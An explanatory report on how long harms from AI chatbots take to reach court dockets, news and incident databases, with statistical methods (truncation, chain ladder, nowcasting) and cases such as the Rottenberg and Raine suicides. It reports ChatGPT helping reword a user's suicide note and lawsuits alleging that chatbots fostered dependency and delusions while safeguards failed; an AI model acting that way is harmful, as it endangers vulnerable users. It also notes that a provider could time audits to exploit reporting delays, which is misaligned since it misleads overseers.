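# The delay between harm caused by AI and its detection through reports, lawsuits and the press

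## How a harm gets from a conversation to the public record

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms someone, the reporting delay is the time from the date the harm begins (its onset) to the date it enters a record that somebody counts, whether a court docket, a news report, an incident database or a regulator's file. With chatbots, the delay can run to months or years. The user comes to harm at home, at work or in hospital, and the company that runs the chatbot may hear nothing about it.

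Researchers, developers and regulators nevertheless count these records to judge how dangerous a system is. Their counts omit harms that have happened but have not yet been recorded. Harms that will never be recorded are a separate problem, because waiting will not reveal them.

### What a conversation log leaves out

A chatbot provider can store every message and reply. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to come off a medicine, thanks it for the schedule, and has a seizure at work three weeks later. The advice is in the provider's log and the seizure is in a hospital file, and nothing connects them until someone who knows about both does. A claimant who loses a benefit after filling in a form on a chatbot's bad advice learns of the refusal by post, outside the chat. If a user dies, the log stops, just as it does when a user gets bored or moves to a rival product.

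*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), by Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, all at Microsoft, starts from this gap. The paper notes that measuring psychological harm requires assessing changes in users' beliefs and feelings or following users through a trial, and that telemetry (the usage data a running system sends back) contains neither kind of information. The researchers therefore built detectors for eight behaviours in the chatbot's replies, such as claiming emotions or presenting itself as a substitute for human company. Each hit is a precursor signal, a sign in the log that may precede harm but is not itself harm, and the paper warns against treating any single hit as evidence that a user suffered.

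Providers' monitoring may miss some harms. According to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, incidents with diffuse effects may come to light only if the affected people report them. Even in generative AI cloud services, where engineers have strong reasons to install good alarms, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the faults in an analysis the paper cites.

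### Five steps and six filters

A harm that becomes public goes through five steps. First, someone uses an AI system. Second, the harm begins. Third, someone links the harm to the system, a step called attribution. Fourth, that person, or another who has heard about it, tells a lawyer, a journalist or an official. Fifth, a clerk or an editor enters the case in a record.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. They use "detection" to mean only that the harm occurs and that someone could notice it. From here on, this report uses the word in its more usual, stronger sense, to mean the point at which someone who can act on or publish the information knows about the harm and its link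 to AI.

A harm must be noticed before it can be reported, and this step mainly loses cases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 AI incidents involving children, acknowledges that slow-building harms, such as growing dependency, rarely produce a discrete event to report. If a child gradually withdraws from friends, for example, a journalist has no date or document to work from.

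A family may take months to attribute a harm to a chatbot, or may never do so. This depends partly on whether a record of the conversation exists and survives until somebody looks for it. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, removes it from the account at once and schedules it for permanent deletion. A long delay can therefore mean that the harm is never attributed, because the evidence may be deleted before anyone looks.

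Cases can also be delayed or lost at disclosure. Lawyers need time to prepare a suit, reporters need time to check a story, and some families prefer to stay silent. The next filter is capture, when a database picks up a published report. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, depends largely on volunteers who happen to read an article and submit it. Cases are added late when volunteers are slow to find the article, and are missed when no volunteer reads it.

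Some harms are left out of a record because they fall outside its definition of an incident, and they will stay out unless the definition changes. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers only "critical safety incidents", such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. A user's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot would ordinarily meet the database's definition but not the law's, no matter how quickly someone reported it.

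These filters favour some victims over others. Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking chatbot reply in the United States to reach a database easily once it has gone viral and the company has issued a statement. They contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No claimant there can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

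### A death in February, a log in July

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked in health policy, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her family discovered that she had been confiding in ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist called Harry. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, published the family's account in The New York Times as *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025). *My daughter used ChatGPT as a therapist, then took her own life* (2025), an interview with Reiley in The Times, gives several exact dates.

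| Step | Date | Days after death |
|---|---|---|
| Use: she gives ChatGPT the therapist prompt | About October 2024 | – |
| She tells the chatbot of a plan to end her life | Early November 2024 | – |
| Her parents learn that she is suicidal | 14 December 2024 | – |
| Onset, taken as the death | 4 February 2025 | 0 |
| Attribution: her best friend finds the log | A weekend in July 2025 | 151 to 173 |
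| Disclosure: the essay appears | 18 August 2025 | 195 |
| Entry in the AI Incident Database | 18 August 2025 or later | 195 or more |

Most of the delay came before anyone connected the death to a chatbot. The parents had known since December that their daughter was in danger, and in February they knew she was dead, but they had no reason to think of a chatbot. Reiley and the friend searched the daughter's phone, outgoing mail, voice memos and journals before the friend thought of the chat logs. The log ran to nearly 1,800 pages, according to MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), and much of it concerned recipes, cover letters and other everyday tasks. The messages the family read had no dates, so they had to work out the chronology from the contents and their own memories.

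Reiley's essay puts the discovery five months after the death, and RNZ's *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note* puts it at six. A July weekend falls between five and six months after the death, so the accounts hardly conflict. The date chosen for the start of the harm makes a bigger difference. Publication came 195 days after the death, but the delay was 247 days if the harm began with the crisis of 14 December.

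The story came out within three to six weeks of the friend opening the log. That was probably unusually fast, because few bereaved families include a journalist who can write the story herself.

Attribution in this sense means a link, which falls well short of proof of cause. "I am not blaming AI for her death," Reiley told The Times, though she called a product that potentially harms vulnerable users faulty. She said the chatbot repeatedly urged her daughter to seek help, but also helped reword her daughter's last note to her parents. OpenAI told NPR, whose report MPR News carried, that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses in such moments with advice from mental health experts.

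The parents decided not to sue, so this death will never appear in a count of harms based on court dockets, though it appears after 195 days in a count based on newspapers.

A database can also hide a delay by recording the publication date as the incident date. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1190* is dated 18 August 2025, the day the essay was published, so a researcher who measures from the incident date to publication gets zero. *Incident 1192* (2025), about 16-year-old Adam Raine, is instead dated 11 April 2025, the day he died. His parents sued on 26 August, 137 days later, alleging that ChatGPT's design fostered his dependency and that its safeguards failed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the report date as the usual one in AI incident data and notes that it can be days to months after the event.

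### Rates, and what is missing from a count

A count of harms means little without some measure of how much people used the system. Exposure is the amount of use over which harm could have occurred, in whatever unit suits the case: users, user-months, conversations or, for a self-driving car, miles. The harm rate is the number of harms divided by exposure:

harm rate = harms ÷ exposure

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many chatbot conversations in the United States involved a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. Conversations with these bad replies rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but their rate fell from roughly 60% to 33% because the total number of conversations seeking support rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million. The figures are rough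 because they apply OpenAI's published percentages to every other company's chatbot. They count bad replies, which are visible in a log, and don't measure how many of those users later came to physical harm.

For harms outside the conversation an analyst has to rely on reports, and then needs two further quantities. One is the reporting delay. The other is the reporting fraction, the share of all harms that will ever enter the record in question, however long one waits. The six filters suggest why this fraction may be small, because the losses multiply. If 70% of the harms that reach each filter get through it, the share that passes all six is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12%. (The 70% is invented. Nobody has measured the real figures for chatbots.)

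An invented count shows how delay and loss differ. Three chatbots each had one million user-months of use in the same month.

| Chatbot | Harms that happened | In the record after six months | In the record after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, all reported in the end | 2 | 10 |
| B | 10, of which 8 are never reported | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2, both reported early | 2 | 2 |

At six months, every chatbot has the same apparent rate in the record, 2 harms per million user-months. For every million user-months, eight of A's harms have yet to enter the record, which statisticians call right truncation, and eight of B's never will. After two years, A's recorded rate has risen to its true value of 10 per million, while B's is still 2.

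Waiting therefore lets an analyst tell A from B, but not B from C, which really is five times safer. To tell B from C, the analyst needs evidence about the reporting fraction from outside the record, such as a survey of users or a search of death certificates.

### Three clocks

Statements about delay often omit the starting point. The count can start when the harm began, when the company learned of it, or when the company released the model, and these starting points give very different figures for the same case.

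Time since onset is the reporting delay in the strict sense. Analysts need this measure to estimate how many harms have already happened but will be recorded later.

Most legal reporting deadlines run from the date the company became aware of the harm. OpenAI knew of the Rottenberg case no later than 18 August 2025, when its spokeswoman commented for the essay. If the company had first heard of the case that day and filed a report within two weeks, the report would have looked prompt, even though the death had occurred more than six months earlier. A regulator who saw only the time between awareness and report could conclude that harms surface quickly. The European Commission's template for serious incidents includes a start date, an end date and a date of detection, which should separate the time since the harm from the time since the company learned of it. But as Sidhu and colleagues point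 out, the Commission does not formally define these dates. It is unclear, for example, whether a company has detected a harm when its software flags an alarming message or only when an employee hears that the user has died.

Time since a model's release combines the time before a person came to harm with the time the family took to go to court, so it does not measure reporting delay. OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model named in the Raine entry, in May 2024. Raine died about 11 months later, and the lawsuit came 137 days after his death, about 15 months after the release. In July 2026, some 26 months after the release, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs its own incident monitor, listed another suit over the same model. The OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Contributed to Alabama Woman's Suicide* (2026) says the family of Christian Faith Madison, aged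 29, alleges that prolonged use fostered delusions that led to her death.

Counting from a model's release rather than from each conversation can also make the model look safer than the evidence allows. When a developer points out that a model has been available for a year with no reported deaths, that year is the time since release. If use was steady, the average conversation took place only six months ago, and if use was growing, more recently. A death like Rottenberg's, which took 195 days from onset to publication, would not yet have been reported if the onset fell in the second half of the year.

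## How reporting delay distorts an estimated harm rate

An analyst who counts the harms that began in some past month will usually count too few. If t is the month of onset and T is the date of the count, then

expected reports by date T = true harms in month t × reporting fraction × F(T − t)

Here F is the share of eventual reports that arrive within a given delay, so F(6) is the share that arrive within six months of onset. F starts near zero and rises towards one as the delay grows. Dividing by the month's exposure gives the same relation for rates, so the recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the reporting fraction and by F. *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (Verbelen, Antonio and colleagues, 2019) reviews versions of this model, without the reporting fraction, for late insurance claims and late disease reports.

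To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that every harm is eventually recorded and that delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of five months. The share of harms recorded within u months is then F(u) = 1 − e^(−u/5), and an unrecorded harm has the same chance of being recorded in the next month however long ago it occurred. The five-month mean is invented, but it falls between the delays for the Raine lawsuit (137 days) and the Rottenberg essay (195 days).

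### A decline that never happened

Let 100 harms begin every month. The record then looks like this:

| Time since the middle of the month of onset | Harms that happened | Harms in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5 months | 100 | 90 |
| 5.5 months | 100 | 67 |
| 2.5 months | 100 | 39 |
| 0.5 months | 100 | 10 |

A chart of these counts by month of onset falls by almost nine-tenths in under a year, although the harm has stayed the same.

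Such a decline could easily be mistaken for the effect of a safety measure. Suppose a developer changed its model's safety training six months ago and the change had no effect, so 600 harms began in the six months before it and 600 in the six months after. The record now contains about 495 of the earlier harms and 251 of the later ones, so the change appears to have halved the harm. If the analyst repeats the comparison a year later, the counts are about 590 and 568, and most of the apparent benefit has disappeared.

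The distortion depends on how delays are distributed as well as on their mean. If half of all reports took one month on average and the other half nine, the overall mean would still be five months. The record would then contain 22 of the newest month's 100 harms, instead of 10 with the single exponential, but the remaining reports would arrive more slowly. Two years after onset, the record would still lack 3.5 of every 100 harms, compared with 0.8 with the single exponential.

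### New services and growing ones

When a service is new, all its harms are recent. If use has been steady for L months since launch and the mean delay is m, averaging F over those months gives the share of all harms so far that the record contains:

known share = 1 − (m/L) × (1 − e^(−L/m))

If the mean delay is five months, about 25% of the harm caused so far is known three months after launch, 42% after six months, 62% after a year and 79% after two years. A chatbot launched three months ago would appear less than a third as dangerous as an equally dangerous one launched two years ago.

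Growth has a similar effect on older services, because it keeps the average harm recent. Suppose use has long grown at a continuous rate g. The number of harms that began a months ago is then e^(−ga) times today's number, and the record contains a share 1 − e^(−a/m) of them. Summing over all past months gives a simple result:

known share = 1 / (1 + gm)

If use doubles every year, g is 0.058 per month and the known share is 78%. If use doubles every quarter, g is 0.231 and the known share is 46%.

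Dividing the reports that arrive this month by this month's use also gives a rate that is too low by the same factor, 1/(1 + gm), because those reports concern harms from earlier months, when fewer people used the service. A slowdown in growth can then look like a rise in danger. If a company's use went from doubling every quarter to doubling every year, its recorded rate would eventually climb by about two-thirds, even if the true rate of harm stayed the same.

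When use of a service is shrinking, the estimated harm rate is too high rather than too low. If use halves every year, dividing this month's reports by this month's use overstates the true rate by about 40%. After a developer withdraws a model, reports about it can keep arriving even though it has no users.

All these shortfalls are in addition to the harms that are never reported. If only 12% of harms were ever recorded, as in the earlier invented example, and use doubled every quarter, the true rate would be about 18 times the recorded rate.

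### Why known cases make the delay look short

Right truncation distorts the measured delays as well as the counts. A harm that began two months ago can be in the record only if it was reported in under two months, and similar harms that take longer to report are missing. The delays of known cases are therefore too short on average, so using them to correct the counts corrects too little.

If all the harms began in the last six months, at a steady pace, and the true mean delay was five months, the known cases would have an average delay of only 1.6 months. That average would rise to 2.7 months after a year of steady harms and 3.8 months after two years. An analyst who treated 1.6 months as the true mean would conclude that the six-month-old record was 73% complete, when it was 42% complete, and adjusting the count on that basis would give only 57% of the true total.

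People often confuse right truncation with right censoring. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) explains that an analyst with censored data knows that a case exists and that its second event has not yet happened, whereas in truncated data the case is missing altogether. A regulator who has only lawsuits to count from has truncated data, because people whose harm has not yet led to a lawsuit are missing from it. The regulator would have censored data if it had a file on every chatbot user who had come to harm, including those whose families had not yet connected the harm to the chatbot.

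Growth makes the problem worse. As an epidemic grows, recent cases are over-represented in the data, which makes delays look shorter than they are, and the reverse happens as it declines. Charniga and colleagues call this distortion dynamical bias. In the exponential example, the average delay among known cases is m/(1 + gm), or 2.3 months if use doubles every quarter.

The error can be large in real data. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, studied 304 early COVID-19 deaths in Britain with known dates of first symptoms. The mean time from symptoms to death in the sample was 7.1 days. Correcting for truncation with a gamma distribution raised the estimated mean to between 19 and 36 days, depending on the fitting method and the assumed growth rate.

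Drug safety reports, which resemble reports of AI harm more closely, have the same flaw. Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*, studied 64 French patients who developed lymphoma after treatment with anti-TNF drugs, which suppress inflammation. They measured the time from the start of treatment to the lymphoma. This interval differs from the reporting delay but is truncated in the same way. Ignoring truncation gave a mean of 135 weeks under two of the three curves they tried and 171 under the other. The corrected means were 193, 567 and 581 weeks. In their simulations, raising the sample from 100 cases to 500 barely reduced the bias of the uncorrected method, so more reports of the same kind would have helped little.

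### Reading the delays backwards

The crudest correction is to discard the newest data. Seaman and colleagues left out the last four days of deaths because about 80% of deaths reached the health authorities within four days. If delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of five months, an analyst would have to discard the last eight months of data to reach 80% reporting, or the last fifteen months to reach 95%. If a developer replaces its product every year, these cutoffs would leave little or no data on the current version.

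Statisticians developed a better method during the AIDS epidemic. In *Inference Based on Retrospective Ascertainment*, Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1989) analysed patients who had apparently caught HIV from a blood transfusion. Patients entered the data only when they developed AIDS, and researchers then worked out when they had been infected. Harms attributed to chatbots are recorded in much the same way, since the date of onset is established after the report. In *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times* (1991), Kalbfleisch and Lawless extended the approach to the lag between an AIDS diagnosis and its report.

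A small table of invented counts illustrates the method. Each row covers the harms that began in one quarter, and each successive column shows how many of them were on record after another quarter. The lower right is empty because the analyst is working at the end of the fourth quarter and those counts are not yet available.

| Quarter of onset | By the end of that quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Three quarters later |
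|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 20 | 52 | 70 | 77 |
| Q2 | 24 | 58 | 84 | |
| Q3 | 28 | 70 | | |
| Q4 | 30 | | | |

A naive analyst would note that 102 of the 261 known harms entered the record in their quarter of onset, and conclude that 39% of reports are that quick. The reverse-time method starts from the longest delay and works down:

1. Only Q1 has had three further quarters. Of its 77 reports, 70 had arrived within two quarters, or 91%.
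2. Q1 and Q2 have both had at least two. Of their 154 reports within two quarters, 110 had arrived within one, or 71%.
3. Q1, Q2 and Q3 have all had at least one. Of their 180 reports within one quarter, 72 had arrived in the quarter of onset, or 40%.

About 26% of reports (91% × 71% × 40%) arrive in the quarter of onset, rather than 39%. The method works because each step uses only quarters for which the analyst could have seen both the shorter and the longer delay.

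The table has two weaknesses. The 91% rests on a single row, and an error in it carries through to every later figure. Seaman and colleagues advise shortening the window when too few cases have had time to show the longest delays. The second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that all these percentages are shares of the reports that arrive within three quarters, and the table contains no information about how many take longer. Seaman and colleagues show that the share of delays that fit inside the observation window could in theory be anything between 0 and 1 without changing the fit to the data.

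An analyst can fit a smooth curve and extend it past the window, but the estimate then depends on which curve the analyst chooses. In the COVID-19 data, the estimated share of eventual deaths that came more than 30 days after the first symptoms ranged from 21% to 88%, depending on the curve and fitting method. Some of the curves that disagreed most beyond the window looked much alike inside it. Kalbfleisch and Lawless reported the same problem in 1989, finding that the transfusion data were not enough to determine the total number of people infected.

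### The insurers' chain ladder

Insurers have to set money aside for accidents that have happened but have not yet been reported to them. They call these claims incurred but not reported. *Joint estimation of insurance loss development factors using Bayesian hidden Markov models* (2024) notes that all the claims on a set of policies may take years to come in and settle. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2026) describes the chain ladder as the most widely used reserving technique in non-life insurance. The paper applies it to payments, but it works equally well on claim counts.

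The chain ladder uses the same triangle and works forwards. For each step from one column to the next, the analyst adds up the rows that have reached the later column and divides the later total by the earlier one:

- from the quarter of onset to one quarter later: 180 ÷ 72 = 2.5
- from one quarter later to two: 154 ÷ 110 = 1.4
- from two quarters later to three: 77 ÷ 70 = 1.1

Each quarter's latest count is then multiplied by the factors for all its remaining steps. Q4 has three steps left, so its multiplier is 2.5 × 1.4 × 1.1 = 3.85.

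| Quarter of onset | In the record now | Multiplier | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 77 | 1 | 77 |
| Q2 | 84 | 1.1 | 92 |
| Q3 | 70 | 1.54 | 108 |
| Q4 | 30 | 3.85 | 116 |
| All | 261 | | 393 |

The raw counts suggest that harm peaked in Q2 and then fell by nearly two-thirds. After correction it rises in every quarter.

The factors are the reciprocals of the reverse-time percentages: 1 ÷ 2.5 is 40%, 1 ÷ 1.4 is 71% and 1 ÷ 1.1 is 91%. *Claim Reserving via Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023) credits Hiabu with demonstrating this one-to-one correspondence in 2017. Actuaries and AIDS researchers had developed essentially the same correction in different forms, and both forms have the same limitation. As Verbelen and colleagues point out, the basic chain ladder assumes that every claim is reported by the end of the triangle. Actuaries can add a "tail factor" for later claims, but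 they have to get its size from outside the triangle. If a fifth of reports took longer than the triangle covers, every total in the last column would need to rise by 25%.

The chain ladder also needs a fair number of reports. Each Q4 report counts as 3.85 harms, so if chance alone had produced 25 or 35 reports instead of 30, the estimate would have been 96 or 135. If Q4 had produced no reports, the estimate would have been zero. Richman and Wüthrich's version excludes this case by requiring every cumulative figure to be positive. For rare harms from a recent AI model, however, an empty newest row is normal, and a chain ladder would estimate zero harms for that quarter even though most reports had not had time to arrive. An analyst can use zero reports to set an upper limit on the number of harms, but this needs different mathematics.

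Unreported cases need a separate estimate, even when there is detailed data on the known ones. Richman and Wüthrich extend the chain ladder with neural networks that use each claim's history, but their extension covers only claims the insurer has already received.

### Nowcasting

Nowcasting means estimating how many events have already happened from those reported so far and the known pattern of delays. The chain ladder is a simple form of it. Fuller versions, which epidemiologists used during the COVID-19 pandemic, model the events and the delays together. The procedure that Verbelen and colleagues propose runs roughly as follows:

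1. Start with a rough estimate of the missing reports, for which they use the chain ladder.
2. Treating the filled-in table as complete, fit one model to the number of events in each period and another to the delays. The event model can include exposure, seasons or other influences.
3. Use the fitted models to recalculate how many reports are missing from each empty cell.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle down.
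5. Add the expected missing reports to the ones already in hand, with an interval to show the uncertainty.

The event model can give a nonzero estimate for a quarter with no reports, where the chain ladder gives zero, because it can use exposure and data from other periods. Suppose earlier quarters suggest a rate of 10 harms per million user-months, and the newest quarter had one million user-months of use but no reports so far. If 26% of reports arrive in the quarter of onset, the analyst would have expected 2.6 reports by now and still expects 7.4 later, so the nowcast is 7.4 harms.

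That figure comes almost entirely from the assumption that the service is as dangerous as before. This is sensible for a stable product, but whether it is true of a newly released model is what the developer and the regulator want to find out.

Analysts can check nowcasts against past data. Verbelen and colleagues recommend making a nowcast as of an earlier date, using only the reports received by then, and comparing it with the reports that arrived later. Repeating this for a series of dates shows whether the delay pattern has been stable. Abraham and colleagues have applied nowcasting to AI incident data before dividing by exposure, but they conclude that inferring anything about risk from such models still requires expert judgement.

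### Why none of this recovers the reporting fraction

The checks compare predicted reports with actual reports. Harm that nobody ever reports appears in neither, so a nowcast can pass every check and still miss most of the harm.

In the basic equation, multiplying the true number of harms by ten and dividing the reporting fraction by ten leaves the expected number of reports unchanged in every cell of the triangle. The chain ladder's estimate of 393 harms covers only those whose reports will have arrived by the end of the triangle. If the reporting fraction were 12%, the true number would be about 3,300. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) states that, without further assumptions, the solution in which every event gets reported always fits the data.

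Stoner and Economou (2019), in *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data*, built a model that handles late and missing reports together. They found that, without observations of the true count, researchers cannot use it to distinguish a low incidence with a high reporting rate from a high incidence with a low reporting rate. Adding variables does not necessarily help. A model of chatbot harms might show more reports per user in countries with many English-language newspapers, but this could mean that chatbots do more harm there or that journalists find more of it. Stoner and colleagues (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, note that their framework provides no automatic way to decide whether such a variable relates to incidence or to reporting.

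Stoner and colleagues name two kinds of outside information that would help: some counts that the analyst knows to be complete, or a well-founded prior estimate of the reporting probability. They used a prior estimate for tuberculosis. For an AI harm, a complete count might come from one hospital where researchers asked every patient with a given injury about chatbot use.

Estimating a trend in the harm rate requires fewer assumptions than estimating its level. If the reporting fraction is unknown but constant, it cancels when the analyst divides one quarter's corrected rate by another's, so if the corrected rate doubles, the true rate has doubled too. But it is a strong assumption that the fraction stays constant. Leroy and colleagues made a similar assumption about drug reactions and defended it for a slow and serious disease such as lymphoma, while listing several things known to affect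 reporting: how serious the reaction is, how old the patient is, how new the drug is and how long ago the patient took it.

### When publicity changes the record

The corrections all estimate the delay pattern from past reports and apply it to recent ones. A famous lawsuit can make people report sooner, so that the past pattern no longer applies.

In the same triangle, if heavy press coverage in Q4 prompted victims to come forward sooner, 50 reports might arrive within the quarter instead of 30, while the true total remained 116. The chain ladder would multiply 50 by 3.85 and give an estimate of 193, showing a surge in harm that had not happened. If lawyers instead began to hold cases back to file them together, reports would arrive later than usual, and the corrected figures would fall even if harm had not.

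Publicity can also bring in old cases that would otherwise never have been recorded. Suppose for simplicity that this affects only Q1, whose count at the end of the year becomes 105 instead of 77. The last factor rises from 1.1 to 1.5, and the method applies it to every later quarter. The estimated total rises from 393 to about 536, so 28 additional reports add about 143 estimated harms. If the coverage was a single event, most of that increase is spurious, because Q2, Q3 and Q4 will not each get similar publicity three quarters after onset. If only a small fraction of harms is ever reported, the inflated total might by chance still be closer to the true number than 393 was.

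Reverse-time estimation goes wrong in the same way, since it uses the same ratios. It would now put the share of reports that take three quarters at a third, up from 9%. A nowcast blends the old delay pattern with the new one unless the analyst specifies when the pattern changed. Verbelen and colleagues suggest including such change-points when delays shift, and cite an example from AIDS surveillance. But an analyst needs several quarters of reports after the change to measure the new pattern, and demand for an estimate tends to be highest right after the publicity.

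Publicity increases the number of reports that arrive at the same time, whatever the date of onset, so a surge it causes appears along a diagonal of the triangle, while a real rise in harm appears along a row. An analyst might see the difference with 30 reports a quarter, but probably not with three.

The date at which people first recognise a type of harm also affects how long the delay appears. The transfusion data that Kalbfleisch and Lawless used contain no cases diagnosed before 1982. *Smoothing methods to estimate the hazard rate under double truncation* (2021) explains that doctors could not have classified cases properly before then. A person infected in 1978 could therefore enter the data only if AIDS took at least about four years to develop. This truncation makes delays look too long because it leaves out cases that developed quickly, whereas right truncation makes delays look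 too short.

Something similar would happen if nobody thought to attribute a certain kind of harm to chatbots until, say, 2025. A case from early 2023 could then enter the record only after a delay of about two years or more. If the old cases had mostly long delays and the new ones short delays, an analyst might conclude that detection had become faster, even though the two kinds of truncation could produce the whole pattern.

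### Delays that differ between groups

Analysts often want to compare harm rates, for instance between teenagers and adults or between two companies' products. If the reporting delay were the same for everyone, it would distort both rates by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. But suppose two groups suffer the same number of harms, and reports take three months on average in one group and nine in the other. Of the harms that began six months ago, the record contains 86% in the faster group and 49% in the slower one, so the faster group appears to suffer almost 80% more harm. Correcting both counts with a single pooled delay curve doesn't remove this difference, because it multiplies them by the same number.

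Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied*, measured an effect of this kind in American medical records. The delay was in recording patients' race, not their illness, but it affects comparisons similarly because patients whose race is still missing are left out. The records covered 5.3 million adults from more than 1,000 primary care practices. Race was recorded late for 73% of them, and at least 60 days late for over half.

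Patients in the late group were older, visited the doctor more often and were less healthy, and White patients were over-represented among them. Every update had a timestamp, so the researchers could reconstruct what an assessment would have found at any earlier date. They took about 1.8 million patients from the first quarter of 2018, kept the health outcomes fixed, and varied only how much of the race data had arrived. At the end of the quarter, 59% of these patients had a recorded race.

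Early estimates of how common each condition or test was within a racial group were off by 2.15 percentage points on average, and most were too low. The national estimates were worst for a diabetes blood test, with the rate for Hispanic patients 5.56 points too low. Some local errors were larger, and about 13% of estimates for individual practices were off by more than 10 points. In Arkansas, early data showed almost no gap in hypertension between Hispanic patients and those of Asian or Pacific Islander origin. Nearly complete data for the same patients and quarter, available three years later, showed a gap of more than 5 points.

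The researchers also tried to fill in the missing race data from patients' names and addresses, a common technique. This reduced the average error within groups for all six health measures but significantly improved comparisons between groups for only three, partly because it tended to overestimate how common the conditions were among minority patients. Gosciak and colleagues warn that a provider could exploit reporting delays, deliberately or not, to get a more favourable audit. A developer that chose the date of its own safety comparison would have the same opportunity.

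Their study covers only delay and excludes the roughly 900,000 patients whose race the researchers could never establish. Charniga and colleagues recommend estimating delays separately for groups when there is reason to expect them to differ. This is practical with millions of patients, but an analyst who split 30 reports from the latest quarter between two age groups and three companies would have only about five for each combination of age group and company. Multiplying by 3.85 would then turn a difference of two reports into a difference of nearly eight estimated harms.

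## What providers' own logs show and miss

A chatbot provider's logs record each message as the user sends it, so the provider can count messages with almost no reporting delay, without waiting for a lawsuit or news story. The same logs record how much people use the chatbot, which is needed to calculate rates. However, most of what a provider can count this way is conversation that may precede harm, rather than harm itself.

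### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts those percentages into numbers of people, assuming roughly 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages | People per week |
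|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one user can show several signs. In the first row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general.

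OpenAI produces such figures by writing detailed guides to what these conversations look like, reviewing its definitions with outside experts, and using a system that flags matching conversations. Rare conversations are hard to count accurately. OpenAI compares the task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a test caught 99% of the people who have the disease and wrongly flagged 1% of those who don't, then among a million people it would flag 99 of the 100 who are ill and 9,999 who are healthy. About 99% of its flags would be false.

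An analyst can correct for these errors by measuring the system's precision (the share of flagged users who really belong in the category) and its recall (the share of users in the category whom it flags):

true share = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

If a system flagged 0.15% of users with a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%, the true share would be 0.30%. If precision were 40% and recall 80%, it would be 0.075%. OpenAI calls its figures its best estimates and may already have corrected for such errors, but it published neither its precision nor its recall. It also warned that later measurements might not be comparable, so a rise or fall since October 2025 could come from a change in the system alone.

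A weekly rate also doesn't show how many different people raised suicidal plans over a year. At 1.2 million people a week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to 62 million, if they were different people each week.

OpenAI also estimated that ChatGPT's replies fell short of its guidelines 65% less often in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less often in those about emotional reliance, than with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August 2025. The logs allowed this comparison within about ten weeks of that release. If harms took an average of five months to appear in lawsuits or news stories, as in the invented example used earlier, a record built from those sources would by then have contained only about a fifth of the harms that began in those weeks.

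OpenAI measured the improvement in replies, though, and did not measure what happened to the users. Judging replies is also partly subjective. Clinicians who rated them agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The same publication reports that the new model complied with the guidelines in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to provoke bad replies, so the remaining 9% is not a failure rate for ordinary users.

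### From a signal to a harm

All three weekly percentages are rates of precursor signals. A user who tells ChatGPT about a plan for suicide may have had the plan for years, and the reply may have led that person to call a helpline. Turning a signal rate into a harm rate takes three more quantities, none of which a provider can read off its log:

- p, the share of flagged users who come to serious harm within some period
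- b, the share of them who would have come to that harm without the chatbot
- c, the share of all the harms caused by the chatbot that fall on flagged users

Then

harm rate = signal rate × (p − b) ÷ c

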